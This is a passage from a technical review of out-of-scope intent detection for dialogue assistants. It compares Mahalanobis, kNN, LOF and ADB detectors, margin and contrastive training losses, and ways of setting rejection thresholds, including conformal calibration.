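| | Cosine between class means | Length of class means | Cosine between a sentence and its class mean |
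|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, CLINC150 | 0 ± 0.08 | 19.75 ± 0.23 | 0.96 ± 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, ROSTD | −0.05 ± 0.13 | 18.09 ± 0.36 | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| RoBERTa, SNIPS | −0.16 ± 0.12 | 18.57 ± 0.64 | 0.98 ± 0.04 |
| CNN, CLINC150 | 0.35 ± 0.11 | 23.07 ± 1.38 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |

The class means of 150 intents can be at most about a right angle apart on average, because the average cosine between K directions cannot fall below −1/(K − 1), which is −0.007 for K = 150. RoBERTa's class means on CLINC150 are at roughly right angles and have a length of 19.75, so two of them are 19.75 × √2 ≈ 28 apart. A sentence vector of the same length, with a cosine of 0.96 to its class mean, is only 5.6 from that mean. For the CNN, the same calculation gives 26 between class means and 9 from a sentence vector to its class mean, so its classes are much less distinct.

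This geometry explains why unknown sentences stood out past the 150th component in the plots by Podolskiy and colleagues. Known sentences stay close to the 150 class means, so they vary little in the remaining directions. Unknown sentences can deviate more there because training never drew them towards any class mean. If the known data has a variance of 0.01 in one of these directions, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the Mahalanobis score, while a typical known sentence adds about 1.

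Known and unknown sentences differed less clearly in the CNN, whose class means partly share a direction and whose sentences scatter more widely. The Mahalanobis distance still beat MSP with the CNN on every data set except SNIPS, so the detector benefits from compact classes with means in different directions but does not require them.

Without fine-tuning, the features barely separate the classes. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) measured this on news headlines sorted by topic. In RoBERTa's original features, the class means were on average 3.1 degrees apart, while headlines lay 9.2 degrees from their own class mean, so the topics formed a single cluster. After one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data), the means were 88.7 degrees apart and headlines lay 33.9 degrees from theirs.

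The researchers hid some topics to serve as unknown data. Before fine-tuning, headlines on hidden topics were only 0.1 degrees farther from the nearest class mean than headlines on known topics. After one epoch, the difference was 12.2 degrees. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 55.0 to 87.7 percent for Mahalanobis distance and from 81.6 to 92.5 percent for kNN distance.

The kNN result shows that the original features hold some useful information that the plain Mahalanobis distance misses. Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance succeeds on a BERT without fine-tuning, which suggests the same thing.

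The class clusters also affect the choice of k for kNN distance. On newsgroup posts, Uppaal and colleagues found that detection stayed strong until k reached the size of a class, between 400 and 600 posts. Beyond that, even a post from a known class has its k-th neighbour in another class, so its distance looks like that of an unknown post. With pretrained features there are no class clusters, and a large k did not hurt detection.

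### When pretrained features do better

In the same study, Uppaal and colleagues found that pretrained features were almost perfect when the unknown text came from a different kind of source. The known texts were newsgroup posts, and the unknown texts came from seven other collections, including film reviews, image captions and the unknown sentences of CLINC150. The Mahalanobis detector accepted between 0 and 1.2 percent of the unknown texts with pretrained features, and between 8.7 and 28.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

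Most of these tests are too easy to show much about how well a detector rejects unknown intents. Chen and colleagues report an average length of 289 tokens (word pieces) for newsgroup posts and 9 for CLINC150's unknown sentences, so a rule that only counted words would separate most of them. A harder test used two collections of film reviews with the same positive and negative labels but different styles. With long reviews as the known data and short ones as the unknown, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 0.4 percent of the short reviews as known on pretrained features and 61.8 percent on fine-tuned ones.

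Chen and colleagues tested the same RoBERTa model on both kinds of unknown text. Four tests used text from new classes, and the other four used text from the same classes in a different style. The table gives the percentage of unknown texts that each detector accepted, averaged over five runs, with the threshold set to accept 95 percent of known texts. The last column is a combined score.

| Known data, unknown data | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, pretrained | kNN, fine-tuned | kNN, pretrained | Combined |
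|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, unknown intents | 12.3 | 73.3 | 13.5 | 70.7 | 14.9 |
| ROSTD, unknown intents | 1.1 | 31.3 | 0.7 | 18.5 | 1.5 |
| AG News, hidden topics | 64.1 | 87.6 | 60.6 | 81.9 | 63.3 |
| News Category, hidden topics | 58.2 | 90.1 | 56.5 | 84.6 | 64.8 |
| Short film reviews, long ones | 91.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Long film reviews, short ones | 47.8 | 1.5 | 56.8 | 1.5 | 8.2 |
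| Tweets, Wikipedia comments | 88.5 | 44.4 | 83.7 | 33.1 | 53.4 |
| Wikipedia comments, tweets | 96.3 | 73.7 | 95.6 | 80.0 | 85.9 |

Fine-tuned features gave better detection in every test with new classes, but worse detection in every test with a new style. An unknown intent is usually a new class in a familiar style, because customers phrase unsupported requests much like supported ones. Fine-tuning is therefore the right choice for most intent detectors.

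Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning erases general information about language that the classifier does not need. To test this, they saved the model at several points while fine-tuning it on short film reviews. For each saved version, they trained small classifiers to predict, from its features, how long a sentence was and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places. Accuracy on both tasks fell as fine-tuning went on, and so did the AUROC for detecting long reviews.

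That is only a correlation, so they also tried three ways of fine-tuning that preserve more of the original features. The most effective trained the classification layer alone first and then the whole network. Across the four style tests, it cut the average share of unknown texts accepted from 81.0 to 60.3 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for pretrained features. However, it raised the share accepted from new classes from 33.9 to 41.6 percent. The result supports their explanation and shows that one set of features could not detect both new styles and new classes well.

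Their remedy, called GNOME, uses both sets. It computes the Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained features (d_pre) and on the fine-tuned ones (d_ft), and puts both on the same scale before averaging:

d = ½ × [ (d_pre − m_pre) / s_pre + (d_ft − m_ft) / s_ft ]

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on known validation sentences. The developer has to run a second encoder on every sentence. On the two intent sets, the combined score did slightly worse than the fine-tuned features alone, so the second encoder is useful only if the assistant also receives other kinds of text, such as pasted emails. Even then, a supported request in an unusual style would also be far from the known sentences in the pretrained encoder's features, so the detector might reject a request that the classifier could have handled.

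#### How long to fine-tune

Uppaal and colleagues tested detection with newsgroup posts as the known data and sentences from news and Wikipedia as the unknown. The Mahalanobis distance became slightly worse at detecting the unknown text as fine-tuning continued. Its AUROC fell from 96.1 percent after one epoch to 94.5 percent after ten, while the classifier's accuracy rose from 79.1 to 85.8 percent. The AUROC of MSP rose from 75.7 to 83.3 percent over the same epochs but stayed well below that of the distance.

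Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping early as a compromise when the outliers are text from another domain. When the outliers were news topics held out of training, they found that fine-tuning improved detection with every training loss they tried. Podolskiy and colleagues warn that overfitting could distort the geometry on which the Mahalanobis distance relies, though they did not test this.

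Training only the classification layer, with the encoder frozen, avoids the problem but gives a poor classifier. On the newsgroup posts, it reached about 61 percent accuracy after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86 percent after ten.

#### Two training runs, two rankings

Training the classifier differently can change MSP's results by more than the gap between any two detectors. Chen and colleagues and Podolskiy and colleagues both fine-tuned RoBERTa on ROSTD and measured the share of unknown sentences accepted at the same setting. MSP accepted 51.2 percent in the first study and 1.8 percent in the second, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted about 1 percent in both. The two groups tuned their models differently and may have used different sizes of RoBERTa, and neither discusses the gap. These results suggest that the Mahalanobis distance is less sensitive than MSP to the details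 of fine-tuning.

The ranking of the detectors also changes with the encoder. On LSTM features from CLINC150, kNN distance and energy both beat the Mahalanobis distance. On fine-tuned RoBERTa, Chen and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance did best, accepting 12.3 percent of unknown sentences, followed by kNN distance (13.5), LOF (14.6), energy (15.8) and MSP (19.1). Part of the change may be due to the metric, since the LSTM studies reported F1 after a threshold. On ROSTD, kNN distance was slightly ahead of the Mahalanobis distance, and LOF accepted 4.7 percent of unknown sentences.

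### Which layer and which tokens

A transformer produces one vector per token in every layer, and the developer has to reduce these to a single feature vector. The usual choices are the vector of a special first token in the last layer or the average over all tokens. RoBERTa's standard classifier then passes the vector through an additional dense layer before computing the logits. The detector can use features from before or after that layer.

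Uppaal and colleagues got better results with features taken before the dense layer when the unknown text came from another source. In the test with news and Wikipedia sentences, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 28.5 percent of unknown texts with features from before the layer and 37.3 percent with features from after it. The choice hardly mattered for hidden news topics, which are closer to unknown intents. There the AUROC was 87.7 percent before the layer and 88.7 percent after it.

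The choice of tokens matters a great deal for pretrained features. When Chen and colleagues replaced the first token with the average over all tokens in the last layer, the share of unknown texts accepted in the four new-class tests fell from 70.7 to 56.4 percent. Averaging the first and last layers reduced it to 47.5 percent. The same changes raised the share in the style tests from 29.9 to about 36 percent. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no difference between the first token and the average, but they compared them only on tests where detection was already nearly perfect.

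There is less evidence for fine-tuned features. Colombo and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance performed worse when they averaged over all layers. LOF may be especially sensitive to how the feature vector is built, since two studies that built it differently got very different results on StackOverflow.

A larger encoder does not always improve detection. After fine-tuning, BERT, RoBERTa and a RoBERTa three times as large accepted 33.1, 33.9 and 34.6 percent of unknown texts in the new-class tests by Chen and colleagues. Podolskiy and colleagues, however, found that larger models did better on CLINC150, and they credited RoBERTa's advantage over BERT to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. Chen and colleagues saw this advantage mainly in their style tests with pretrained features, where BERT accepted 60.6 percent and RoBERTa 29.9 percent.

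### The large margin cosine loss

The ordinary softmax loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct intent. Once that probability is close to 1, the loss is close to 0, and training has little effect on the sentence's position. The sentences of an intent can therefore stay spread out as long as the classifier labels them correctly. To get tighter classes for LOF, Lin and Xu borrowed the large margin cosine loss from face recognition. Later papers call their combination of this loss and LOF "DeepUnk".

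The loss first scales the feature vector and the weight vector of each class to length 1. The logit for class j then depends only on the angle θ_j between the two vectors. For a sentence whose correct class is y, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / ( exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + sum of exp(s cos θ_j) over all other classes j ) ]

The margin m makes training harder by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct class's cosine. Lin and Xu set m to 0.35 and the scaling factor s to 30. Scaling is necessary because cosines only range from −1 to 1, so without it, the probability of the correct class could never exceed about 5 percent with 150 classes.

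Suppose a sentence has a cosine of 0.7 with the correct intent and 0.5 with the only other intent. Without the margin, the scaled difference is 30 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 6, the probability of the correct intent is 99.8 percent, and the loss is almost 0. With the margin, the difference becomes 30 × (0.7 − 0.35 − 0.5) = −4.5, the probability falls to 1.1 percent, and the loss is 4.5. Training therefore keeps moving the sentence towards its class until the correct cosine exceeds the other by well over 0.35.

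Lin and Xu compared the two losses on a bidirectional LSTM, using LOF as the detector each time. The figures are open F1.

| | SNIPS, 25% known | SNIPS, 50% | SNIPS, 75% | ATIS, 25% | ATIS, 50% | ATIS, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOF, softmax loss | 76.0 | 69.4 | 65.8 | 67.3 | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| LOF, margin loss | 79.2 | 84.1 | 78.8 | 69.6 | 63.4 | 39.6 |

The gain reached 14.7 points on SNIPS but never exceeded 2.3 on ATIS. Lin and Xu attribute this to how much the intents differ within each dataset. The SNIPS intents come from different domains, so a softmax classifier can separate them with a simple rule, without forming tight classes. The ATIS intents all concern flights, and unknown intents can overlap with known ones in meaning, which tighter classes do not fix.

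Fan and colleagues repeated Lin and Xu's comparison on an LSTM with an attention layer, which weights the words of a sentence by importance, and found almost the opposite. On SNIPS with half the intents known, LOF had an F1 of 80.4 with either loss. On ATIS, the margin loss added between 1.7 and 4.7 points. Their F1 mostly reflects classification, so it could hide a large change in detection. Their result is therefore only weak evidence against the gain that Lin and Xu found on SNIPS.

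### A loss that shapes each class as a Gaussian

Fan and colleagues also objected to the margin loss. They argued that losses based on softmax and angles give each class a long, narrow shape that points outwards from the origin, with little space between neighbouring classes. They wanted round, dense clusters, which should suit LOF better, so their method, SEG (semantic-enhanced Gaussian mixture), trains the encoder to make each class follow a normal distribution.

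Let d_k be the squared Mahalanobis distance from a sentence to the mean of class k. If all classes are equally common and share one covariance, the first part of the loss is a softmax over these distances:

L_class = −log [ exp(−½ d_y) / (sum of exp(−½ d_k) over all classes k) ]

The second part, the generation loss, penalises distance from the correct mean directly:

L_gen = ½ d_y + a constant

The total loss is L_class + 0.5 × L_gen. Suppose a sentence has a squared distance of 40 to the correct mean and 80 to the only other mean. L_class is then practically 0, because the classifier gives the correct label a probability of almost 1. L_gen is 20, so training still pulls the sentence towards the correct mean.

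SEG is "semantic" because it computes each class mean by running the intent's name or description through the same encoder, so intents with related names should get nearby means. The method also allows a margin m, which multiplies the distance to the correct mean inside L_class. Fan and colleagues set m to 1 in their experiments, which turns the margin off.

SEG's largest gains were on the Chinese dialogue corpus with 30 intents. With half the intents known, it scored 79.0, compared with 70.9 for the margin loss. A version without the intent names scored 76.8, so most of the gain came from the Gaussian shape. On SNIPS, SEG beat the margin loss by at most about 1.5 points, and on ATIS it scored lower than the margin loss with 25 and 50 percent of the intents known.

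### The same losses on BERT

When Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the methods on the same BERT model, the gains mostly disappeared. The table shows means over the three known-class ratios, with LOF as the detector in every column.

| | Softmax loss | Margin loss | SEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77, F1 over all classes | 74.4 | 74.0 | 61.5 |
| CLINC150, F1 over all classes | 83.1 | 82.4 | 50.8 |
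| StackOverflow, F1 over all classes | 54.6 | 62.7 | 53.2 |
| BANKING77, open F1 | 64.6 | 65.1 | 43.9 |
| CLINC150, open F1 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 53.8 |
| StackOverflow, open F1 | 5.9 | 35.7 | 5.0 |

The margin loss made no real difference on BANKING77 and CLINC150. On StackOverflow, LOF failed almost completely without it and reached a still poor open F1 of 35.7 with it. ADB reached 84.3 on the same dataset with ordinary softmax features, so replacing the detector helped far more than replacing the loss.

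One possible reason for the missing gains is that Zhang, Xu and colleagues froze all of BERT's transformer layers except the last, so the margin loss could change only a small part of the network. Lin and Xu had trained their whole LSTM with that loss. Nobody in these studies repeated the comparison with every layer trained, so this explanation is a conjecture.

The number of intents may matter more than the encoder. A classifier that has to separate 150 intents needs fairly tight classes whatever the loss, so a margin loss has little to add. In support of this, Zeng and colleagues found that a margin loss raised LOF's score by only half a point for an LSTM trained on all of CLINC150's intents, so the similar result with BERT need not be due to the encoder. No one has tested this explanation directly, for example by training on growing subsets of one data set.

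SEG's poor results need another explanation, because SEG also made the classification of known intents worse. On CLINC150 with 75 percent of the intents known, its known F1 was 42.7, compared with 87.2 for LOF with the softmax loss. Its open F1 was 40.7, although rejecting every sentence would have scored about 58.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest that SEG depends heavily on the meaning of the intent names and fails when the intents have complicated meanings. This explanation doesn't seem to fit CLINC150 well, since many of its intents have plain names such as "weather" and "make call". When Fan and colleagues left out the names, scores on the Chinese corpus changed by only 1 to 2 points.

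The number of features may be a better explanation. Fan and colleagues used 12 features on SNIPS and the Chinese corpus and only 4 on ATIS, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues used 768 in their shared set-up. The Mahalanobis distance sums one term per feature, so with 768 features the distances in the loss could be 64 times as large as with 12. Settings that worked for small distances may not work for large ones. This explanation is also untested.

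#### Training on distance

DA-ADB, the method that Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed, changes the training in a milder way. For each sentence it measures the distance to the nearest class mean and to the second nearest, and computes

γ = exp(distance to the second nearest mean − distance to the nearest mean)

The method multiplies the feature vector by γ and classifies by cosine similarity, with longer vectors getting larger logits. A sentence at distances 3 and 4 from two intents gets a γ of 2.7, while one at distances 3 and 3.1, nearly midway between them, gets 1.1. The smaller γ gives that sentence smaller logits and a larger loss, so training concentrates on it.

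DA-ADB improved on ADB with the ordinary loss by at most 1.7 points of mean F1 over all classes on any of the three data sets. With 75 percent of the intents known, it was about half a point worse than ADB on BANKING77 and CLINC150. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also found that a larger scaling factor in the cosine classifier, which makes the classes more distinct, could help with few known intents but hurt badly with many. They suppose that tight boundaries then exclude too many sentences with known intents.

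### Contrastive losses, and matching the loss to the detector

Contrastive losses compare training sentences with one another. The supervised contrastive loss takes a sentence i in a batch of training examples and rewards the network for placing it near the other sentences with the same intent:

L_i = −average over p of log [ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / (sum of exp(z_i · z_a / τ) over all other sentences a) ]

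Here z is the feature vector scaled to length 1, p runs over the sentences that share the intent of i, and τ is a temperature. A low temperature makes small differences in similarity matter more. A sentence with similarity 0.9 has 20 times the weight of one with similarity 0.6 when τ = 0.1, but only 1.5 times the weight when τ = 0.7. Uppaal and colleagues got the best detection with τ = 0.1 on 20 newsgroup topics and τ = 0.7 on two kinds of film review.

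Zhou, Liu and Qiu (2022), in *KNN-Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Domain Intent Classification*, criticise earlier methods for implicitly forcing the features of known intents into a compact region and assuming that no unknown intents lie there. An intent such as "freeze account" may include both blunt commands and long stories about a stolen wallet. Pulling these two groups together can make the intent's region include the space between them, where an unknown request might fall. A contrastive loss restricted to nearest neighbours avoids this by pulling each sentence only towards nearby sentences of the same intent, which can leave the two groups apart.

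Mou and colleagues built their method, UniNL, on the same idea and argued that a detector works best when the training loss produces the structure the detector relies on. LOF compares local densities, but the margin loss does not train local structure. GDA assumes normal distributions, but neither cross-entropy nor the supervised contrastive loss guarantees them. They therefore paired kNN distance with a neighbour-based contrastive loss, then trained the classifier further with cross-entropy.

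Their experiments let us test this argument, because they combined four detectors with three losses on the same LSTM. The figures are open F1 scores on CLINC150 with all 150 intents known.

| | Cross-entropy | Supervised contrastive | Neighbour-based contrastive | Gain, last loss over cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 54.9 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 12.1 |
| LOF | 58.8 | 61.8 | 66.3 | 7.5 |
| GDA | 65.2 | 67.7 | 70.4 | 5.1 |
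| kNN distance | 72.3 | 74.2 | 76.5 | 4.2 |

The new loss seems to improve the features for every detector, and matching seems to add little to that. If matching were the main benefit, kNN distance should have gained the most, but it gained the least. MSP, which does not use distances, gained the most, partly because it had more room to improve. Even so, MSP closed 27 percent of its gap to a perfect score, while kNN distance closed 15 percent. On the smaller version of the data set, LOF gained the most, 8.7 points against 6.1 for kNN distance.

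The table also shows that a detector can do well without a special loss. kNN distance scored 72.3 with plain cross-entropy, higher than the other three detectors scored with any loss.

#### Contrastive training on pretrained encoders

The gains are smaller on transformers. With BERT and all of CLINC150's intents known, Mou and colleagues report an open F1 of 78.9 for UniNL, 76.4 for Zhou and colleagues' method and 76.5 for ADB, which needs no contrastive training. On BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known, UniNL scored 92.5 and Zhou and colleagues' method scored 90.2.

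Chen and colleagues found that adding a contrastive loss when fine-tuning RoBERTa did not help the Mahalanobis distance reject unknown intents. A supervised contrastive loss raised the share of unknown sentences accepted from 12.3 to 12.9 percent on CLINC150 and from 1.1 to 3.4 percent on ROSTD. A contrastive loss with a margin raised it to 12.4 and 11.1 percent. Accuracy on CLINC150's known intents was about 96 percent with or without either contrastive loss. The margin loss did help when the unknown text had a different style, cutting the average share accepted from 81.0 to 51.7 percent.

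Uppaal and colleagues also saw no benefit from the supervised contrastive loss on hidden news topics, but one of their comparisons is unreliable. Their main results list the same eight figures for this loss and for cross-entropy, so one row is probably a copy of the other. In a second set of results, taken after the dense layer, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 88.7 percent with cross-entropy and 87.8 percent with the contrastive loss.

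Contrastive training may have less to improve in a large pretrained encoder because fine-tuning already produces tight, well-separated classes, as Podolskiy and colleagues measured. But the studies differ in encoder, detector and measure, and none varied the encoder alone.

Recent work still combines contrastive training with boundaries around each intent, and *DROID* lists several such methods. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (2025) first trains the features with the supervised contrastive loss, then fits an ellipsoid around each known intent using known sentences and artificial negative examples that stand in for unknown ones. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* corrects the covariance estimate instead of changing the training loss.

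### Is a detector that needs special training still post-hoc?

LOF in DeepUnk and kNN distance in UniNL are post-hoc rules, because a developer fits them after training and can also run them on an ordinary classifier. But to get either paper's published scores, the developer has to retrain the classifier with that paper's special loss. A team that rents its classifier from a supplier may be unable to do this, and a team that owns its classifier has to check all the known intents again, because a retrained network can label some sentences differently.

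SEG's training is harder to separate from its detector, because its loss replaces the usual classification layer with distances to class means and so changes the classifier itself. ADB needs no special training. Like ADB, the ellipsoid method fits its boundaries in a separate stage, but its published design includes contrastive training.

For a developer with a classifier already in service, the useful figure is the detector's score with the ordinary loss. This is 72.3 for UniNL on the LSTM, compared with the headline 76.5, and 69.4 for DeepUnk on SNIPS with half the intents known, compared with 84.1. Lin and Xu also tested DOC's per-class thresholds with the same softmax loss, which scored 65.7. LOF therefore improved on those thresholds by about 4 points without retraining the classifier, and the margin loss added about 15 more.

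## Where should the threshold be set?

A detector's score only ranks sentences. The threshold determines which ones are rejected, and a badly placed threshold can make a good score ineffective. In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed Mahalanobis distances on the features of an unmodified large language model, with newsgroup posts as the known texts and a collection built to test logical inference as the source of unknown ones. The distance had an AUROC of 84 percent, but with the threshold set to reject 5 percent of known posts, it caught none of the unknown texts.

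These two results are compatible. Suppose every unknown text scores higher than 84 percent of the known texts but lower than the remaining 16 percent. The AUROC is then 84 percent, yet a threshold that rejects only the highest-scoring 5 percent of known texts accepts every unknown text. A threshold that rejected slightly more than 16 percent of known texts would reject every unknown text.

Finding that better threshold takes unknown examples, which developers rarely have before launch, and the wrong examples can lead to a poor choice. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues tested RoBERTa with five training examples for each of ten credit-card intents. They chose the MSP cut-off that gave the highest sum of accuracy on known sentences and share of unknown ones caught. Accuracy on known test sentences was 81.2 percent when the unknown examples were on remote topics and 64.5 percent when they were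 unsupported credit-card requests. The researchers chose the training settings in the same way, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

### Rules that use only known data

| Rule | What the developer chooses | Where the cut-off comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed value, such as MSP at 0.5 | The cut-off itself | Convention |
| LOF's contamination setting | Share of training sentences to reject | Scores of the training sentences |
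| One-class support vector machine, as in MDF | Roughly the same share | Distances of the training sentences |
| Per-class cut-offs, as in DOC and ADB | Little or nothing | Training sentences of each class |
| Percentile | Share of known sentences to reject | Scores of held-out known sentences |
| Conformal calibration | Upper limit on that share | Scores of held-out known sentences |

A fixed threshold is the weakest rule because the scale of a score depends on the classifier. For example, a top probability of 0.5 means something different with 2 intents than with 150.

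The contamination setting in scikit-learn adapts to the scale, but it counts rejections among the training sentences. The classifier has already drawn those sentences towards their classes, so new sentences with the same intents usually score higher. Mahalanobis distance has the same problem even without any training of the network, because the mean and covariance fit the sentences that produced them. For normally distributed features, a new sentence's squared distance is on average larger than a training sentence's by a factor of about

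n / (n − m)

where n is the number of training sentences and m the number of features. With 768 features and 2,200 training sentences, the factor is 1.54. With 6,800 sentences it is 1.13. A cut-off that rejects 5 percent of the training sentences can therefore reject many more known sentences in use.

Setting the threshold on held-out known sentences avoids this bias. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual rule, which sets the threshold so that a chosen share of known inputs, such as 95 percent, passes. *DROID* also tunes its threshold on known sentences, but it trains on artificial unknown examples, made partly by mixing the features of different intents.

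Setting the threshold at a percentile controls only the error rate on known sentences. In *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024), detectors that accepted 95 percent of known inputs on an image benchmark also accepted between 60 and 96 percent of unknown ones.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a percentile rule with a small correction that gives it a guarantee. The developer sets a limit ε on the share of known sentences the detector may reject and holds out n known sentences as a calibration set.

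1. Compute the outlier scores of the n calibration sentences.
2. Compute k = (n + 1)(1 − ε) and round it up.
3. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold θ, and reject any sentence that scores higher.

With 99 calibration sentences and ε = 0.05, k is 95, so θ is the 95th smallest calibration score. If a new known sentence comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It exceeds θ only if it ranks in the top five, so the probability of rejecting the sentence is 5 percent. This holds however well the score separates known from unknown intents, and the scores need not be normally distributed. The calibration sentences and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities.

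Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study an equivalent form that gives each sentence a p-value:

p(h) = (1 + number of calibration sentences that score at least d(h)) / (n + 1)

The detector rejects a sentence if its p-value, p(h), is at most the threshold ε. If 3 of 99 calibration sentences score at least as high as the new sentence, its p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. P-values from LOF and Mahalanobis distance are on the same scale, unlike the raw scores.

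The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, but a developer has only one. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that the true rejection rate for a given calibration set follows a beta distribution. With a 5 percent limit, the rate's standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points for 99 calibration sentences and 0.7 for 999. Li and colleagues aimed for a 5 percent rejection rate on five sets of known texts and measured rates between 1.1 and 8.6 percent.

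The guarantee is also an average over intents. If a detector rejects 40 percent of the sentences for 10 intents and 2.5 percent for the other 140, the overall rate is still 5 percent. Calibrating each intent separately prevents this imbalance. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) gives the formula, which compares a sentence's score only with the scores of calibration sentences from one class. This requires more data, because a 5 percent limit needs at least 19 calibration sentences per intent. With fewer, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold. CLINC150 has 20 validation sentences per intent, which is just enough, but the usual BANKING77 split has only about 13.

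Exchangeability fails when customers phrase requests differently from the calibration sentences. Li and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 500 BANKING77 requests without changing their intents. Mahalanobis distance, with a 5 percent limit on false rejections, rejected all of them. In a test on film reviews, it rejected 5 percent of new sentences from the same source as the calibration data, as intended.

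Finally, the guarantee does not cover unknown sentences. With 38 BANKING77 intents known and 39 hidden, Li and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector caught only 18 percent of the hidden requests. In *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition*, den Hengst, Altmeyer and colleagues (2024) found a similar weakness with softmax scores. Their system uses conformal calibration to list a sentence's plausible intents, so that the list contains the true one in, say, 99 percent of cases. The assistant proceeds if the list has one intent, asks the user to choose if it has two to seven, and rejects the sentence as too ambiguous if it has more.

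When they treated that last group as unknown, the F1 for detecting unknown sentences on CLINC150 was only 0.07, even though the AUROC was 0.88. The F1 rose to 0.91 after they tuned the error rate and the maximum list length on calibration data that included unknown sentences. The guarantee that the list contains the true intent does not hold for a sentence whose intent is not one of the classifier's classes.

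### ADB: a learned radius for each intent

The adaptive decision boundary (ADB) sets a cut-off per class without asking the developer for a percentage. Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) proposed it in *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*. They first train BERT on the known intents with the ordinary softmax loss and then leave the features as they are. The centre c_k of class k is the mean of its training vectors. Its radius Δ_k comes from a free parameter b_k:

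Δ_k = log(1 + exp(b_k))

This function keeps the radius positive. With b_k = 0, for instance, the radius is 0.69.

Training adjusts b_k to reduce the boundary loss. Let z_i be the vector of training sentence i and y_i its class. The loss is the average gap between each sentence's distance to its centre and the radius of its class:

L = (1/N) × sum over i of | ‖z_i − c_(y_i)‖ − Δ_(y_i) |

Each sentence outside the boundary pushes the radius outwards, and each sentence inside pulls it inwards with equal force. The radii start small, so most sentences lie outside at first and the boundaries expand. Zhang, Xu and Lin describe this as balancing empirical risk, where a tight boundary rejects known sentences, against open space risk, where a loose boundary accepts unknown ones. Their discussion of the results swaps the two terms.

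Suppose a class has five training sentences at distances 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 from its centre. The loss is 2.0 with a radius of 4, 2.2 with a radius of 5, and 5.2 with a radius of 10. It is lowest at the median distance, 4. Moving the farthest sentence from 10 to 100 would not change that, so one distant mislabelled example cannot inflate the boundary much.

A radius at the median should leave half the training sentences outside, but the published results do not fit this. If ADB rejected half of all known test sentences, its known F1 could not exceed 67, even with perfect precision. On BANKING77 with three quarters of the intents known, it was about 86. Zhang, Xu and Lin also say that the final radii contain most known sentences. The trained radii must be larger than the median distance of sentences at test time. One possible reason is dropout, which adds noise to the features and lengthens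 the training distances if it stays on while the radii are learned.

The two papers on ADB state slightly different decision rules. In the 2020 version, the system rejects a sentence only if it lies outside every class's boundary. In the later version by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the system finds the nearest class centre and checks only that class's boundary. A sentence at distance 2 from the centre of a class with radius 1, and at distance 3 from the centre of a class with radius 4, is accepted under the earlier rule and rejected under the later one.

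To test the learned radii, Zhang, Xu and Lin multiplied them by various factors at test time. The unscaled radii did best, and performance was sensitive to scaling in either direction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with DA-ADB. The unscaled radii did best with 25 and 50 percent of the intents known, but radii 1.25 times as large were slightly better with 75 percent known.

These experiments show that the learned radii suit the benchmarks, but the best radius depends on how many test sentences are unknown. When 75 percent of the intents are known, most test sentences are known, and a wider boundary wrongly rejects fewer of them. The boundary loss does not account for the share of unknown sentences, so ADB cannot adjust to an assistant that rarely receives unknown requests.

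### The share of unknown traffic

Suppose a detector keeps 95 percent of known sentences and catches 80 percent of unknown ones. Among 1,000 incoming sentences, its results depend on how many are unknown:

| | Half unknown | One in twenty unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown sentences caught | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Known sentences rejected | 25 of 500 | 47.5 of 950 |
| Precision of rejection | 94 percent | 46 percent |
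| Open F1 | 86 | 58 |

If r is the share of unknown sentences caught, f the share of known sentences rejected, and p the share of traffic that is unknown, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The detector uses the same score and threshold in both columns, but in the right-hand column most of the customers it turns away had a request the assistant could handle. To reach 90 percent precision there while catching 80 percent of unknown sentences, it could reject only about 0.5 percent of known ones, a tenth as many as it does now.

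The share of unknown requests varies between assistants, so developers have to measure it. *HINT3* (2020) collected the queries that three live chatbots received over 15 days and found that intent detection did significantly worse on them than on crowdsourced data. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025), which evaluates on the same queries, notes that the test sets contain many unknown requests.

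Benchmarks set the share of unknown test sentences through the known-class ratio, the fraction of intents treated as known. On BANKING77, 75 percent of the test sentences are unknown when a quarter of the intents are known, and 25 percent when three quarters are known. The open F1 of a detector that rejects every sentence therefore falls from about 86 to 40.

### MDF and the reject-everything baseline

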